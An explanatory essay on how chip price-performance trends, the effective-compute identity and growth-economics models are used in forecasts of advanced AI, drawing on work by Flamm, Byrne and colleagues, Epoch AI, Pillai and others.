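# Semiconductor progress and economic growth as inputs to forecasts of machine intelligence

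## How could chips and economic growth tell us anything about machine intelligence?

Semiconductor progress has let computer chips deliver ever more calculation per dollar since the 1960s. People who forecast advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use this trend to estimate how much calculation AI developers will be able to afford in a future year. They also use theories of economic growth to estimate the effect capable machines would have on output, and some search the history of growth for signs of when such machines will arrive.

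These forecasts need several steps to get from the price of a chip to a date or a growth rate, because cheaper computation does not by itself make machines more intelligent, and a country needs more than intelligent machines to become richer. Researchers have measured some of these steps for decades, but they assume others.

### Chips, nodes and compute

A transistor is a tiny electronic switch that is either on (1) or off (0). *AI Chips*, a primer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as the basic device of computing. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, defines a chip, or integrated circuit, as a group of electronic circuits on one piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon. AI developers mostly use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at the same time.

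Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing methods, or technology node, after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Until the mid-1990s, according to the journalist Samuel Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, that length matched both the transistor's gate, which controls the current, and half the spacing between neighbouring wires. Each generation shrank both by about 30 per cent, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and so allowed twice as many to fit on the same silicon. This is the mechanism behind Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors per chip doubles about every two years.

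Node names later stopped matching the physical dimensions of transistors. Intel's "22-nanometre" transistors of 2011 had gates 26 nanometres long, and half the wire spacing was 40 nanometres. A node name is now a label for a generation, so a forecaster who plots node names against time is tracking marketing as much as engineering. Denser chips still matter because packing transistors closer together makes each one cheaper, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Status of Moore's Law*.

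AI developers ultimately buy compute, which is an amount of calculation usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the compute that goes into an AI system is the total number of FLOP performed. Epoch AI, a research institute, shows how the two connect in *GATE* (2025), its model of AI and the economy. Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $30,000 and performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over a year at full speed, it would perform about 3 × 10²² operations, or about 10¹⁸ for each dollar of the purchase price. Developers who link thousands of chips get less compute per dollar because they also pay for cooling, power supply and fast connections.

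### Training a model and running it

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training means adjusting the millions or billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a large body of data. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or do a job.

*GATE* treats training as a fixed cost, because the developer pays for it once and can then copy the trained model any number of times, much as a firm reuses a discovery from its laboratory. Inference is a recurring cost, because every use takes more compute. Training largely determines what a model can do, while inference compute determines how many copies can work at once.

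Compute spent running a model can partly substitute for compute spent training it, because a model that runs for longer often does better, for instance by producing many candidate answers and keeping the best. Epoch AI works through a case in which running a model with 100 times more compute has the same effect on its abilities as ten times more training. But past a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), more running time cannot make up for too little training.

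### From a cheaper chip to a larger economy

The inference from chips to output has five steps.

The chips needed for a given amount of calculation get cheaper. This is the best-measured step, because engineers and statisticians have decades of prices and specifications to work from, although they get different rates of improvement depending on what they count.

Developers are buying more compute. Their past purchases can be estimated, but forecasters have to assume how much investors will pay for in the future. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimated the total stock of US computing power from official investment figures and found that the falling price of calculation accounted for almost all its growth. Increased spending matters much more for the largest AI systems. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of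 AI*, starts from a 16-fold rise in their training compute every two years. Moore's law accounts for a doubling, so spending must have accounted for the remaining factor of eight.

Algorithmic progress lets software achieve the same result with less compute. Researchers measure it by holding the result fixed and tracking the compute needed to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) took the accuracy that AlexNet, an image-recognition program, reached in 2012 and counted the operations later programs needed to match it. By 2019, programs needed 44 times fewer operations. Hernandez and Brown measured only one task at one level of accuracy, and were unsure how far the result applied to other tasks. The method also can't measure progress when a program does something no earlier program could do, because there is no earlier compute figure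 to compare.

The effect of investment on AI capability can be measured only in part. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) expresses the relationship between investment and performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Hardware (*f*ₕ) converts an investment *i* into a number of operations, and algorithms (*f*ₐ) convert those operations into performance *p*. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a language model's error when it predicts the next word. It improves smoothly with compute, along curves known as scaling laws. A capability, such as solving a programming problem, is harder to quantify and may appear abruptly. Standard tests (benchmarks) measure capabilities only partly. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), published by the USCC, a US congressional advisory commission, cautions that a high score does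 not always carry over to real work. Scaling laws also don't give the amount of compute at which a machine would match a human being, so forecasters supply that number themselves.

For the kind of AI in question, the step where economic output changes is almost all assumption, because nobody has yet observed an economy in which machines can do most jobs. *GATE* uses a simple rule to convert compute into the share of work tasks that AI can perform. Epoch AI concedes that real tasks may depend on one another in complicated ways and that new ones may appear. In the model, part of the extra output then funds more chips and research, and the sequence repeats.

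### The effective-compute identity

The steps that concern money, chips and software combine into one equation:

**effective compute = spending × performance per dollar × algorithmic progress**

Spending is what a developer pays for chips. Performance per dollar is the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. Multiplying the two by the time the chips run gives physical compute, the total number of calculations. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which better software has increased what that compute can achieve since some base year. If this year's methods need half the operations that last year's needed for the same result, effective compute has doubled with no new hardware.

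Hernandez and Brown gave an early version of the definition. They asked how much more efficient it was to train the leading models of 2018 than it would have been to enlarge 2012 models until they performed as well. They multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in physical compute by a 25-fold gain from algorithms and got 7.5 million, a figure they called more speculative than the rest of their paper.

In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $100 million on chips at the start and $1 billion five years later. Over that time, chip performance per dollar quadruples and software becomes 25 times as efficient. Each set of chips runs for one year.

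| | At the start | After five years | Total growth | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $100 million | $1 billion | 10× | 1.58× |
| Operations per dollar | 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4× | 1.32× |
| Physical compute (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁷ | 40× | 2.09× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1 | 25 | 25× | 1.90× |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ | 1,000× | 3.98× |

Suppose a forecaster believes that some capability needs 10²⁹ effective FLOP. On these trends, it arrives in five years. If investors keep the budget at $100 million, effective compute grows 100-fold in those five years, and the capability arrives after seven and a half. If chips stop improving but budgets and software stay on trend, the delay is about fifteen months. In this example, chip progress affects the date least, although it has the best data.

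The equation is true by definition, but projecting each factor separately, as the example did, assumes that the factors are independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. It attributes 88 per cent of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from an older network design to the transformer, which modern language models use, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes improve efficiency more at larger scale. If that is right, a developer with a fixed budget would not get the full 25-fold gain from software, and the estimate of seven and a half years is too optimistic.

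Better software improves every chip a developer already owns, whereas better hardware improves only future purchases. *GATE* models this difference. The identity as written works for one year's purchases, but applying it to a whole stock of chips requires tracking when each was bought.

The fall in the price of running a model can be broken down in the same way, with competition among sellers as an added factor. Competition can lead sellers to cut their profit margins, which lowers prices without any technical progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes the largest part of the fall during 2024 and 2025 to algorithms, a factor of about three a year, and the rest to hardware and competition.

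### Three terms from growth economics

Economists describe output with a production function, an equation that relates inputs to output. A common form, which Douglas and Verstyuk apply to AI research, is *Y* = *A K*^α *L*^(1−α). Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings, computers), *L* is labour, and α is the weight on capital, which they estimate at about 0.45 for the US economy.

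Capital deepening is growth in the capital available to each worker, as when an office gives every clerk a faster computer. Total factor productivity (TFP) is *A*, and its growth is the part of output growth that the inputs do not explain. If output per worker and capital per worker both grow by 2 per cent a year, and capital has a weight of 0.45, capital deepening explains 0.9 percentage points of the growth in output per worker and TFP growth explains the other 1.1. Economists calculate TFP as a remainder because they cannot observe it directly, so it includes errors in measuring the other terms as well as better methods.

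The elasticity of substitution describes how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. It affects how much AI can raise output by automating tasks. If a firm's product needs ten tasks in fixed proportions, the elasticity is zero. Suppose a tenth of the staff work on each task, and machines take over nine of the tasks at almost no cost. If the displaced staff all move to the last task, output can rise at most tenfold. If they leave the workforce instead, output does not rise at all, because the last task still has only the people it had before. *GATE* lets its users choose between these two extremes for displaced workers. When the elasticity is above one, the firm can use more of the cheap tasks and less of the scarce one, and output can keep growing.

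### What counts as machine intelligence

Forecasts of machine intelligence predict different events, some of which are defined by comparing machines with workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 AI researchers, defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used an easier test, which was whether machines could together outdo the median paid human at more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks. A survey by Müller and Bostrom, which *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses, used a still easier test, which was whether a machine could carry out most human professions.

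Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers only to intellectual ability. Korinek defines it as AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level across domains, so a system could qualify without being able to do physical work such as fitting a pipe. To draw conclusions about the whole economy, he also has to assume that capable robots will soon follow.

AI counts as transformative if its economic effect is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Writers differ over how to make this test precise, and some require a particular rate of growth. Transformative AI might come before AGI if narrower systems sped up research enough, or well after it if firms were slow to adopt AGI or regulators were slow to allow its use.

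The choice of definition can move a date by decades. The 2017 paper's respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2061, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey in the same series. The even-chance date for full automation of labour, a similar-sounding milestone defined by occupations, was 122 years away, or around 2138. Müller and Bostrom's looser question had produced a median of 2040, though from a different group of respondents, many of whom came from a conference on AGI. The later survey also instructed respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a date from that question marks when machines could do the work, while output changes only when people use them for it.

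### Evidence about when, and a theory of what follows

Forecasts of machine intelligence use growth economics in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first uses the history of growth, without needing any data on chips, to estimate when some transforming technology will arrive. World output has grown faster in recent centuries than it did for most of human history. A forecaster can fit a curve to that record, find the period in which the curve turns sharply upward again, and take that period as an estimate of when the technology will arrive.

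Growth economics can also be used to study the consequences of machine intelligence. Korinek takes the arrival of AGI as given and asks what would happen next. He argues that before industrialisation, output depended on land and labour, and land was scarce. In the industrial age, it depended on capital and labour, and labour became the bottleneck, so wages rose. With AGI, the production function becomes *Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *M* stands for machines that can replace workers one for one. Firms can build more capital and more of these machines, so no fixed input limits output, and growth speeds up.

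That argument depends on the plus sign between *L* and *M*, which makes people and machines perfect substitutes. It also doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, since even proof that AGI would triple the growth rate would leave the date as uncertain as before. The two uses are connected only where growth funds the technology, as in *GATE*, where early automation raises output, investors put some of the gain into chips and research, and later automation comes sooner than it otherwise would.

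## How fast do chips improve, and by which measure?

Moore's law counts transistors, but a forecaster needs to know what they cost. The economist Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes the cost of making one as a product of two terms:

**cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × silicon area per transistor**

The cost of a transistor is the cost per unit area of good silicon multiplied by the area the transistor occupies. Good silicon is the part of a wafer (the disc on which a factory prints many chips at once) that is free of defects. Until the early 2000s, its cost per unit area rose only slightly over long periods, because larger wafers offset more expensive processing. Nearly all the improvement came from reducing the area per transistor, which a new technology node halves.

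The yearly rate depends on how often a new node arrives. Until the mid-1990s, one arrived roughly every three years. Halving the cost every three years multiplies it by 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.79 each year, a fall of 21 per cent. The industry then moved to a two-year cycle, which gives 0.5^(1/2) ≈ 0.71, a fall of almost 30 per cent.

Economists usually quote the fall in cost, while AI forecasters usually quote the rise in performance per dollar, which makes the same trend look faster. If the cost of a transistor falls by 21 per cent, a dollar buys 26 per cent more transistors. If it falls by almost 30 per cent, a dollar buys 41 per cent more.

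Actual factories did less well than the round numbers suggest. According to figures Intel showed investors in 2015, the area of a transistor shrank by 38 per cent per node between 2002 and 2012, while the cost of processing a given area almost doubled. Intel's cost per transistor therefore fell by only 14 to 18 per cent a year. But a slide Intel showed investors in 2012 implies that the cost fell by 30 per cent a year from 2004 to 2006, compared with 16 per cent in the 2015 version. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from the density of its actual chips to the density of an idealised layout. The decline also slows after 2007 in the 2012 slide, but speeds up by 2014 in the 2015 slide.

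### What happened to microprocessor prices

In a competitive market, prices should eventually follow costs down. Flamm treats 20 to 30 per cent as a minimum annual fall in quality-adjusted prices, because smaller transistors used to be faster and more power-efficient as well as cheaper. The price of computer memory, a commodity with several competing makers, fell much faster in some periods, by about 45 per cent a year in the late 1970s and again in the late 1990s.

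Price changes are harder to measure for microprocessors, the general-purpose chips at the centre of a personal computer, because each new model does more than the last. Statisticians mainly allow for this in two ways. A matched-model index tracks each model's price from one period to the next and averages the changes. A hedonic index uses a regression across many models to estimate how price depends on quality, then calculates how much the price of a given level of quality has changed.

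Suppose a chip costs $200 in each of two years, and in the second year its maker launches another chip that is twice as fast at the same price. A matched-model index shows no change, because the only chip on sale in both years still costs $200. If buyers pay in proportion to speed, a hedonic index that compares each year's new chips shows a 50 per cent fall in price.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that official US figures understated the fall in chip prices because of how they were calculated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used a matched-model method for its producer price index, which tracks the price of the same chip over time. In 2000 and 2001, Intel cut the list price of every new desktop chip within a year of launch. For chips launched between 2010 and 2012, it did so for only about 20 per cent. When list prices are that flat,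 a matched-model index hardly falls, however good the new chips are.

Intel may have kept the list prices of older chips flat while giving large buyers growing discounts, or it may really have charged the listed prices, in which case few people would have bought those chips. Byrne and colleagues reason that the prices of older chips are misleading either way. Their preferred index uses only the first four quarterly prices of each model, and measures quality by scores on SPEC, an industry-standard set of computing tasks. They also built a version that measures quality by technical characteristics, such as clock speed (the number of steps a chip takes per second) and the number of processing cores.

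| Average yearly change in microprocessor prices | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official producer price index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic index, quality from technical characteristics | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Hedonic index, quality from SPEC scores | −42% | −46% | −42% |

The official index and the preferred index differ by 36 percentage points for 2009 to 2013. Replacing the official method with a hedonic index based on technical characteristics closes 8 of those points. The other 28 come from using SPEC scores instead of those characteristics, so the dispute is mostly about how to measure chip quality.

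Flamm rejects the use of SPEC scores alone because they leave out power consumption and built-in graphics, which buyers also care about, and because features can change a chip's production cost without changing its score in the same proportion. He reports that in 2017 two economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Sawyer and So, roughly reproduced the rapid fall in prices, then added technical characteristics to the regression. Statistical tests supported keeping the characteristics, and the estimated price declines became much smaller. Flamm's own hedonic index, built from Intel's list prices and detailed chip characteristics, falls by 50 per cent a year from 2001 to 2004 but by only 3 per cent a year from 2010 to 2014.

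Byrne and colleagues reply that indexes based on characteristics give too much weight to clock speed, which stopped rising around 2004 because faster chips overheated. Intel kept improving its chips in other ways. In Byrne and colleagues' version of the characteristics index, chip quality does not improve between 2010 and 2013, which is hard to believe when SPEC scores were still rising.

Flamm also tested the idea of hidden discounts by comparing list prices with internet retail prices for 163 Intel desktop chips between 2000 and 2010. If discounts on older chips had grown after 2006, retail prices should have fallen further below list prices as chips aged. He found no such change. But he accepts that his test cannot rule out discounts to big computer makers that never reached the retail market.

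The 42 per cent figure relies on SPEC scores, which only about half of Intel's models had, and those models were not typical. Their average launch price fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013, while the average for chips without scores fell only from $198 to $170. Byrne and colleagues checked for bias by showing that matched-model indexes for the two groups moved together, but this is weak reassurance because they reject matched-model indexes for these same years.

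The true fall in Intel's prices after 2009 is uncertain, and probably lies between the highest and lowest estimates. The slowdown in performance growth is much clearer. Both sides find that SPEC scores rose by around 60 per cent a year in the late 1990s. After 2004, Byrne and colleagues find growth of 29 per cent a year on a version of the test that credits extra cores, while Flamm finds 17 to 25 per cent on tests that run one program at a time.

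Flamm also has evidence beyond Intel's price list that costs began to fall more slowly. From 2011 to 2016, one Korean index of memory prices rose by 2 per cent a year, and a broader Japanese index fell by 14 per cent a year, about half its earlier rate. Companies that design chips but pay others to make them complained that transistors had stopped getting cheaper, and Nvidia and AMD skipped a node. Intel's gap between nodes then stretched towards four years. Even if every node still halved the cost, a four-year gap would mean costs fell by only 16 per cent a year. Most of this happened after 2013, when the data of Byrne and colleagues end, so their result could be right for its period even if costs fell more slowly afterwards.

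Progress can also be measured by the cost of a calculation instead of by transistors. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the economist William Nordhaus, tracks this cost from clerks working by hand, through mechanical calculators, to electronic computers. Nordhaus found that progress sped up sharply around the Second World War, before anyone had built an integrated circuit. He also found that prices based on performance fell faster than official ones, as Byrne and colleagues later reported for microprocessors. The series shows that calculation kept getting cheaper through several changes of technology, but it mixes machines that did very different jobs and ends before the chips that now train AI.

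### Chips for AI

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and colleagues (2026) collected specifications for 102 chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted an exponential trend to each characteristic, counting each model once regardless of how many Nvidia sold.

| Nvidia datacenter chips, 2007–2025 | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Yearly growth per dollar |
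|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 62% | 1.43 years | 41% |
| 32-bit operations per second | 51% | 1.67 years | 31% |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years | 8% |
| Release price | 15% | 5.03 years | – |

The bit figure is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between the chip and its main memory. 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, but because prices rose too, speed per dollar doubled only about every two years, or grew by about 41 per cent a year. By coincidence, a two-year node cycle raises the number of transistors per dollar at the same rate.

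The per-dollar figures are less reliable than the rest. Nvidia seldom publishes prices for its datacenter chips, and big customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the chips out of this part of the analysis. They also didn't adjust prices for inflation, which makes the growth per dollar look somewhat slower than it was.

A list of chip models doesn't show which chips developers bought, so in August 2026 Epoch AI estimated quarterly sales for 24 AI chips, including some from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It divided the total performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. On the fitted trend, performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent.

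The calculation for the first and last quarters is short enough to do by hand. Performance per dollar is relative to an Nvidia H100 at its 2025 price, and spending is in billions of 2025 dollars.

| Quarter | Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | Nvidia A100 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| | Nvidia H100/H200 | 0.80 | 1.83 | 1.46 |
| | Other | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
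| | **Total** | | **3.78** | **3.47** |
| Q4 2025 | Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| | Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.30 |
| | Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.63 |
| | Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.87 |
| | Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.58 |
| | Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.78 |
| | **Total** | | **60.12** | **139.77** |

Dividing the products by the spending gives an average of 0.917 in the first quarter and 2.325 in the last. That is a 2.54-fold rise over 2.75 years, or about 40 per cent a year (2.54^(1/2.75) ≈ 1.40).

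The fitted trend is 49 because it uses all twelve quarters, and the first was unusually good. Almost a third of spending that quarter went to the "other" chips, which were better value than Nvidia's. Buyers then turned to the H100, and the average slipped. The fitted line starts at about 0.71, well below the actual 0.917, so it rises further.

Performance per dollar grew at only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then at close to 100 per cent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Neither rate describes a typical year. Because the three years of data contain only one such changeover, the true uncertainty about the long-run rate is probably wider than the published interval.

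### Why the measures disagree

Published rates differ partly because they use different number formats. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and halving the length usually doubles the speed. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, includes this gain. In a 2024 version of the law, Nvidia claimed a 1,000-fold improvement over eight years, or roughly 138 per cent a year, by comparing 16-bit operations on a 2016 chip with 4-bit operations on a 2024 chip. It also counted the gain from sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed when half the numbers are zero. Without the factor of four from the shorter format and the factor of two from sparsity, the improvement is about 130-fold, or 84 per cent a year. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so developers cannot keep shortening numbers for much longer.

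Epoch AI corrects for number format by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, so two 8-bit operations count the same as one 16-bit operation. This works as long as speed exactly doubles when the number of bits halves. But Nvidia's B300 runs 4-bit operations about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit ones, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Its score is therefore more than 50 per cent higher at 4 bits than at 8, which doesn't help a developer whose model needs the 8-bit format.

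All these AI figures also use peak speeds from specification sheets. A chip reaches its peak only in short bursts, because it would overheat if it ran that fast for long. Networking and software slow it further. If developers always achieved the same fraction of the peak, the growth rate would not be affected, but this is doubtful because calculation speeds are growing faster than memory speeds. On the trends Del Sozzo and colleagues report, ten years of progress would make a chip about 127 times as fast at 16-bit operations but less than eight times as fast at moving data to and from memory. Memory speed is the relevant measure for a program that spends most of its time waiting for data. This is often the case when a large language model produces text, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly.

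Performance per dollar depends partly on the seller's profit margin. In Epoch AI's table, Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but the two prices are measured differently. Nvidia's price is what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google built the TPU mainly for its own use, so Epoch AI uses what Google paid its manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would probably pay more. Changes in margins can also affect the trend, as they do for the price of running a model. If Nvidia raised its margin, performance per dollar would grow more slowly than the engineering improved.

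Many developers rent their chips. Rental prices also cover electricity, the building and the cloud company's profit, and they can rise when chips are scarce even as the technology improves, as they did in 2026. Epoch AI's series uses purchase prices for the chip or the module that carries it, and leaves out the rest of the server.

The estimated growth rate also depends on which chips are included. Two Epoch AI studies found that 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 30 per cent a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues later found 41 per cent. The Epoch studies covered about 170 devices, including many that AI developers rarely use. They also treated tensor cores, the circuits that Nvidia added in 2017 for the matrix arithmetic in AI, separately from ordinary cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined the two, arguing that they compete for the same space on the chip.

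### Which measure to use in a forecast

A forecast of AI training compute needs the performance per dollar of AI chips, weighted by what developers buy, in a number format they can use. Transistor costs and microprocessor price indexes are the wrong input because AI training runs on different chips, though they are more useful for studying how computers have affected the wider economy. Epoch AI's series comes closest to the right measure, but it covers only three years, which is a short period from which to project ten or twenty. The longer Nvidia series is a useful check, and growth of about 40 per cent a year is a reasonable central estimate from the two together.

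That figure could still be too high for the future. Nvidia raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold by adding 16-bit circuits in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, which was a one-time gain. Removing a factor of ten from the 18-year trend cuts growth in performance per dollar from 41 to about 24 per cent a year. The adjustment is crude, since Nvidia might have found other improvements if it had not made these, but it shows how much of the trend comes from these additions.

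Memory per dollar is at least as important for forecasting how many AI systems could run at once, and it has grown far more slowly. Rental prices are the better guide to what such a system would cost in a given year.

These choices change forecast dates by years. If a forecast depends on performance per dollar rising 100-fold, that takes between 11 and 12 years at 49 per cent growth a year, just over 13 at 41 per cent, and about 21 at 24 per cent.

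## What produces progress in chips?

A chip company such as Intel designs its own processors but buys its manufacturing machines from specialist suppliers, including ASML, Nikon, Canon and Applied Materials. Better machines let the company make smaller transistors, and better designs get more speed out of the transistors that fit on a chip. *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* (2013), by the economist Unni Pillai, separates these two sources of progress and applies its model to 453 processors that Intel released from 1971 onwards.

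### When a chip company buys new machines

In Pillai's model, equipment makers innovate at random intervals, and each innovation shrinks the smallest transistor their machines can make by the same percentage. The machines that can make transistors of a given size form a vintage. A chip company can skip vintages, and switching to a new one is expensive because its engineers have to perfect the production process again. Intel put the cost of moving to its 32-nanometre vintage at $7 billion.

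A company profits most by replacing its machines only when they fall far enough behind the best available. To measure the gap, the company divides the smallest transistor length that anyone's machines can make by the length its own machines make. This ratio is 1 when the company has the best equipment, and it falls with each innovation the company skips. While the ratio is above a certain threshold, the company does better to wait, because it would pay the full switching cost for a small gain and better machines may arrive soon. When the ratio falls to the threshold, the company switches directly to the best machines available.

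Since every innovation in the model is the same size, the rule amounts to adopting every *n*th one. Pillai estimated from the dates of Intel's 14 vintages that *n* was about four. Consistent with the model, Intel skipped some vintages that equipment makers were selling, and most of its moves shrank transistors by a similar factor, usually around 0.7.

### From smaller transistors to faster chips

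Smaller transistors switch faster, and one assumption of the model is that their speed is inversely proportional to their length. More of them also fit on a chip, which lets it work on several instructions at once. A company could add transistors without new machines by making the chip larger, but dust is then more likely to land on it during production, and the share of chips that work falls exponentially with area. The company therefore keeps the area fixed and shrinks the transistors, fitting four times as many when their length halves.

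Design determines how much speed the extra transistors add. Pillai assumes that performance rises with the number of transistors to the power *e*, the efficiency of the design. Intel's engineers had a rule of thumb that doubling the transistors made a chip about 40 per cent faster, which corresponds to an *e* of 0.5 (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41). Adding the two effects gives

**growth in performance = (1 + 2*e*) × innovations per year × ln(1/*s*)**

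where *s* is the factor by which one innovation multiplies transistor length. The 1 in the brackets stands for faster transistors and the 2*e* for more of them.

| Intel's processors | 1971–1989 | 1990–2000 | 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in performance | 28% | 50% | 23% |
| Equipment innovations per year | 0.92 | 1.96 | 1.90 |
| Design efficiency (*e*) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Speed gain when transistor length falls by a factor of 0.7 | 2.1× | 2.5× | 1.6× |

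Pillai concludes that equipment makers caused the acceleration of the 1990s. Their rate of innovation rose by a factor of 2.13, while better design contributed a factor of only 1.24. After 2000, equipment kept improving at almost the same rate, but design's contribution halved.

Pillai's estimates for equipment and design, 2.13 and 1.24, multiply to 2.64, yet performance growth rose by a factor of only 1.79. Pillai suggests that the true rate of innovation before 1990 was lower than the estimate, which would widen the gap. A likelier reason is that the calculation holds the size of each step constant, whereas Intel's average step was a factor of 0.6 before 1990 and 0.7 afterwards. Equipment improved more often in the 1990s, but in smaller steps. Allowing for this cuts the contribution of equipment to about 1.5 and the product to 1.84, close to the actual 1.79. Equipment still mattered more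 than design, but by much less than in Pillai's figures. None of these estimates can be precise, because they are based on only 13 intervals between vintages.

Heat caused the slowdown after 2000. Intel had planned to keep extending its Pentium 4 design for years, but the new versions ran so hot that they malfunctioned. Intel then switched to putting several processor cores on one chip, which helps only when software can divide its work among the cores.

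There is good evidence that late equipment did not cause the slowdown, but it doesn't show that Intel's designers were doing worse work. The data give only the combined effect, 1 + 2*e*, which was 1.28 after 2000. Pillai gets *e* by assuming that smaller transistors still ran proportionally faster. If heat had cancelled that gain completely, the whole 1.28 would have come from the extra transistors, and *e* would be 0.64, higher than it was before 1990.

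Pillai considers two other explanations. The internet boom might have raised demand for processors, but in the model higher demand changes how often a company switches vintages and how large each step is, without changing average growth. Learning from production volume makes a given chip cheaper over its life, but the average cost of a processor rose slightly between 1993 and 1999, so learning could not have driven the acceleration.

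Evidence from the industry supports the same timing. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, consulted engineers and industry plans and found that new generations of chip technology began to arrive faster between 1993 and 1998. That pace continued in 2004, although the cost of a transistor had been falling more slowly since 2001. Aizcorbe and colleagues attributed this slowdown to the scale of production and the mix of products. Profit margins had also affected prices, so anyone judging the technology by prices alone would have wrongly concluded that manufacturing progress had slowed.

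### Roadmaps

A chip factory needs many kinds of machines from many suppliers. A company that finishes its part of the next generation early gains little if the others are late, so suppliers benefit from a shared timetable.

In 1988 leading US chip companies, which were losing sales to Japanese rivals, set up a research consortium called SEMATECH with an annual government subsidy. Every two years it published a roadmap of the technical barriers to the next generation of chips and possible ways past them. The roadmap later became international, and companies used it to agree on a timeline for the next 15 years.

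The industry analyst Dan Hutcheson has suggested that this coordination caused the faster innovation of the 1990s. The dates fit, but Pillai leaves the question open. One difficulty is that the roadmaps of the 1990s assumed a new vintage every three years, while the actual vintages came every two, so companies were not just keeping to an agreed schedule. They may have treated it as the slowest acceptable pace and tried to beat it, though this is a guess.

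If the chip industry uses roadmaps to plan for a steady rate of improvement and spends whatever it takes to achieve it, the Moore's law trend will look smooth even while it becomes more expensive to maintain.

### Fast and slow lanes

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that slower progress in general-purpose processors pushes users towards specialised ones. For decades, sales of general-purpose chips funded improvements that attracted new users, whose purchases funded further improvements.

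A specialised chip does fewer things but does them better. Its designers can arrange for data to arrive exactly when a particular calculation needs it, run more steps in parallel, and waste less power. But a company pays millions of dollars to design the chip and gets only a one-time jump in performance. How long the advantage lasts depends on how fast general-purpose chips catch up.

Thompson and Spanuth report that the performance per dollar of general-purpose chips rose by 48 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004 and by less than 10 per cent a year after 2008. Suppose a specialised chip starts with ten times the performance per dollar of a general-purpose chip and never improves. At 48 per cent a year, general-purpose chips overtake it in about six years. At 10 per cent, this takes about 24 years, and the longer advantage lets many more users justify the cost of designing a specialised chip.

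Both growth rates come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the first is probably a mistake. The 48 per cent is the yearly fall in the bureau's microprocessor price index, so a dollar bought about 92 per cent more performance each year. This correction makes the slowdown sharper. Byrne and colleagues would consider the later figure too low, though they also found that performance growth had slowed.

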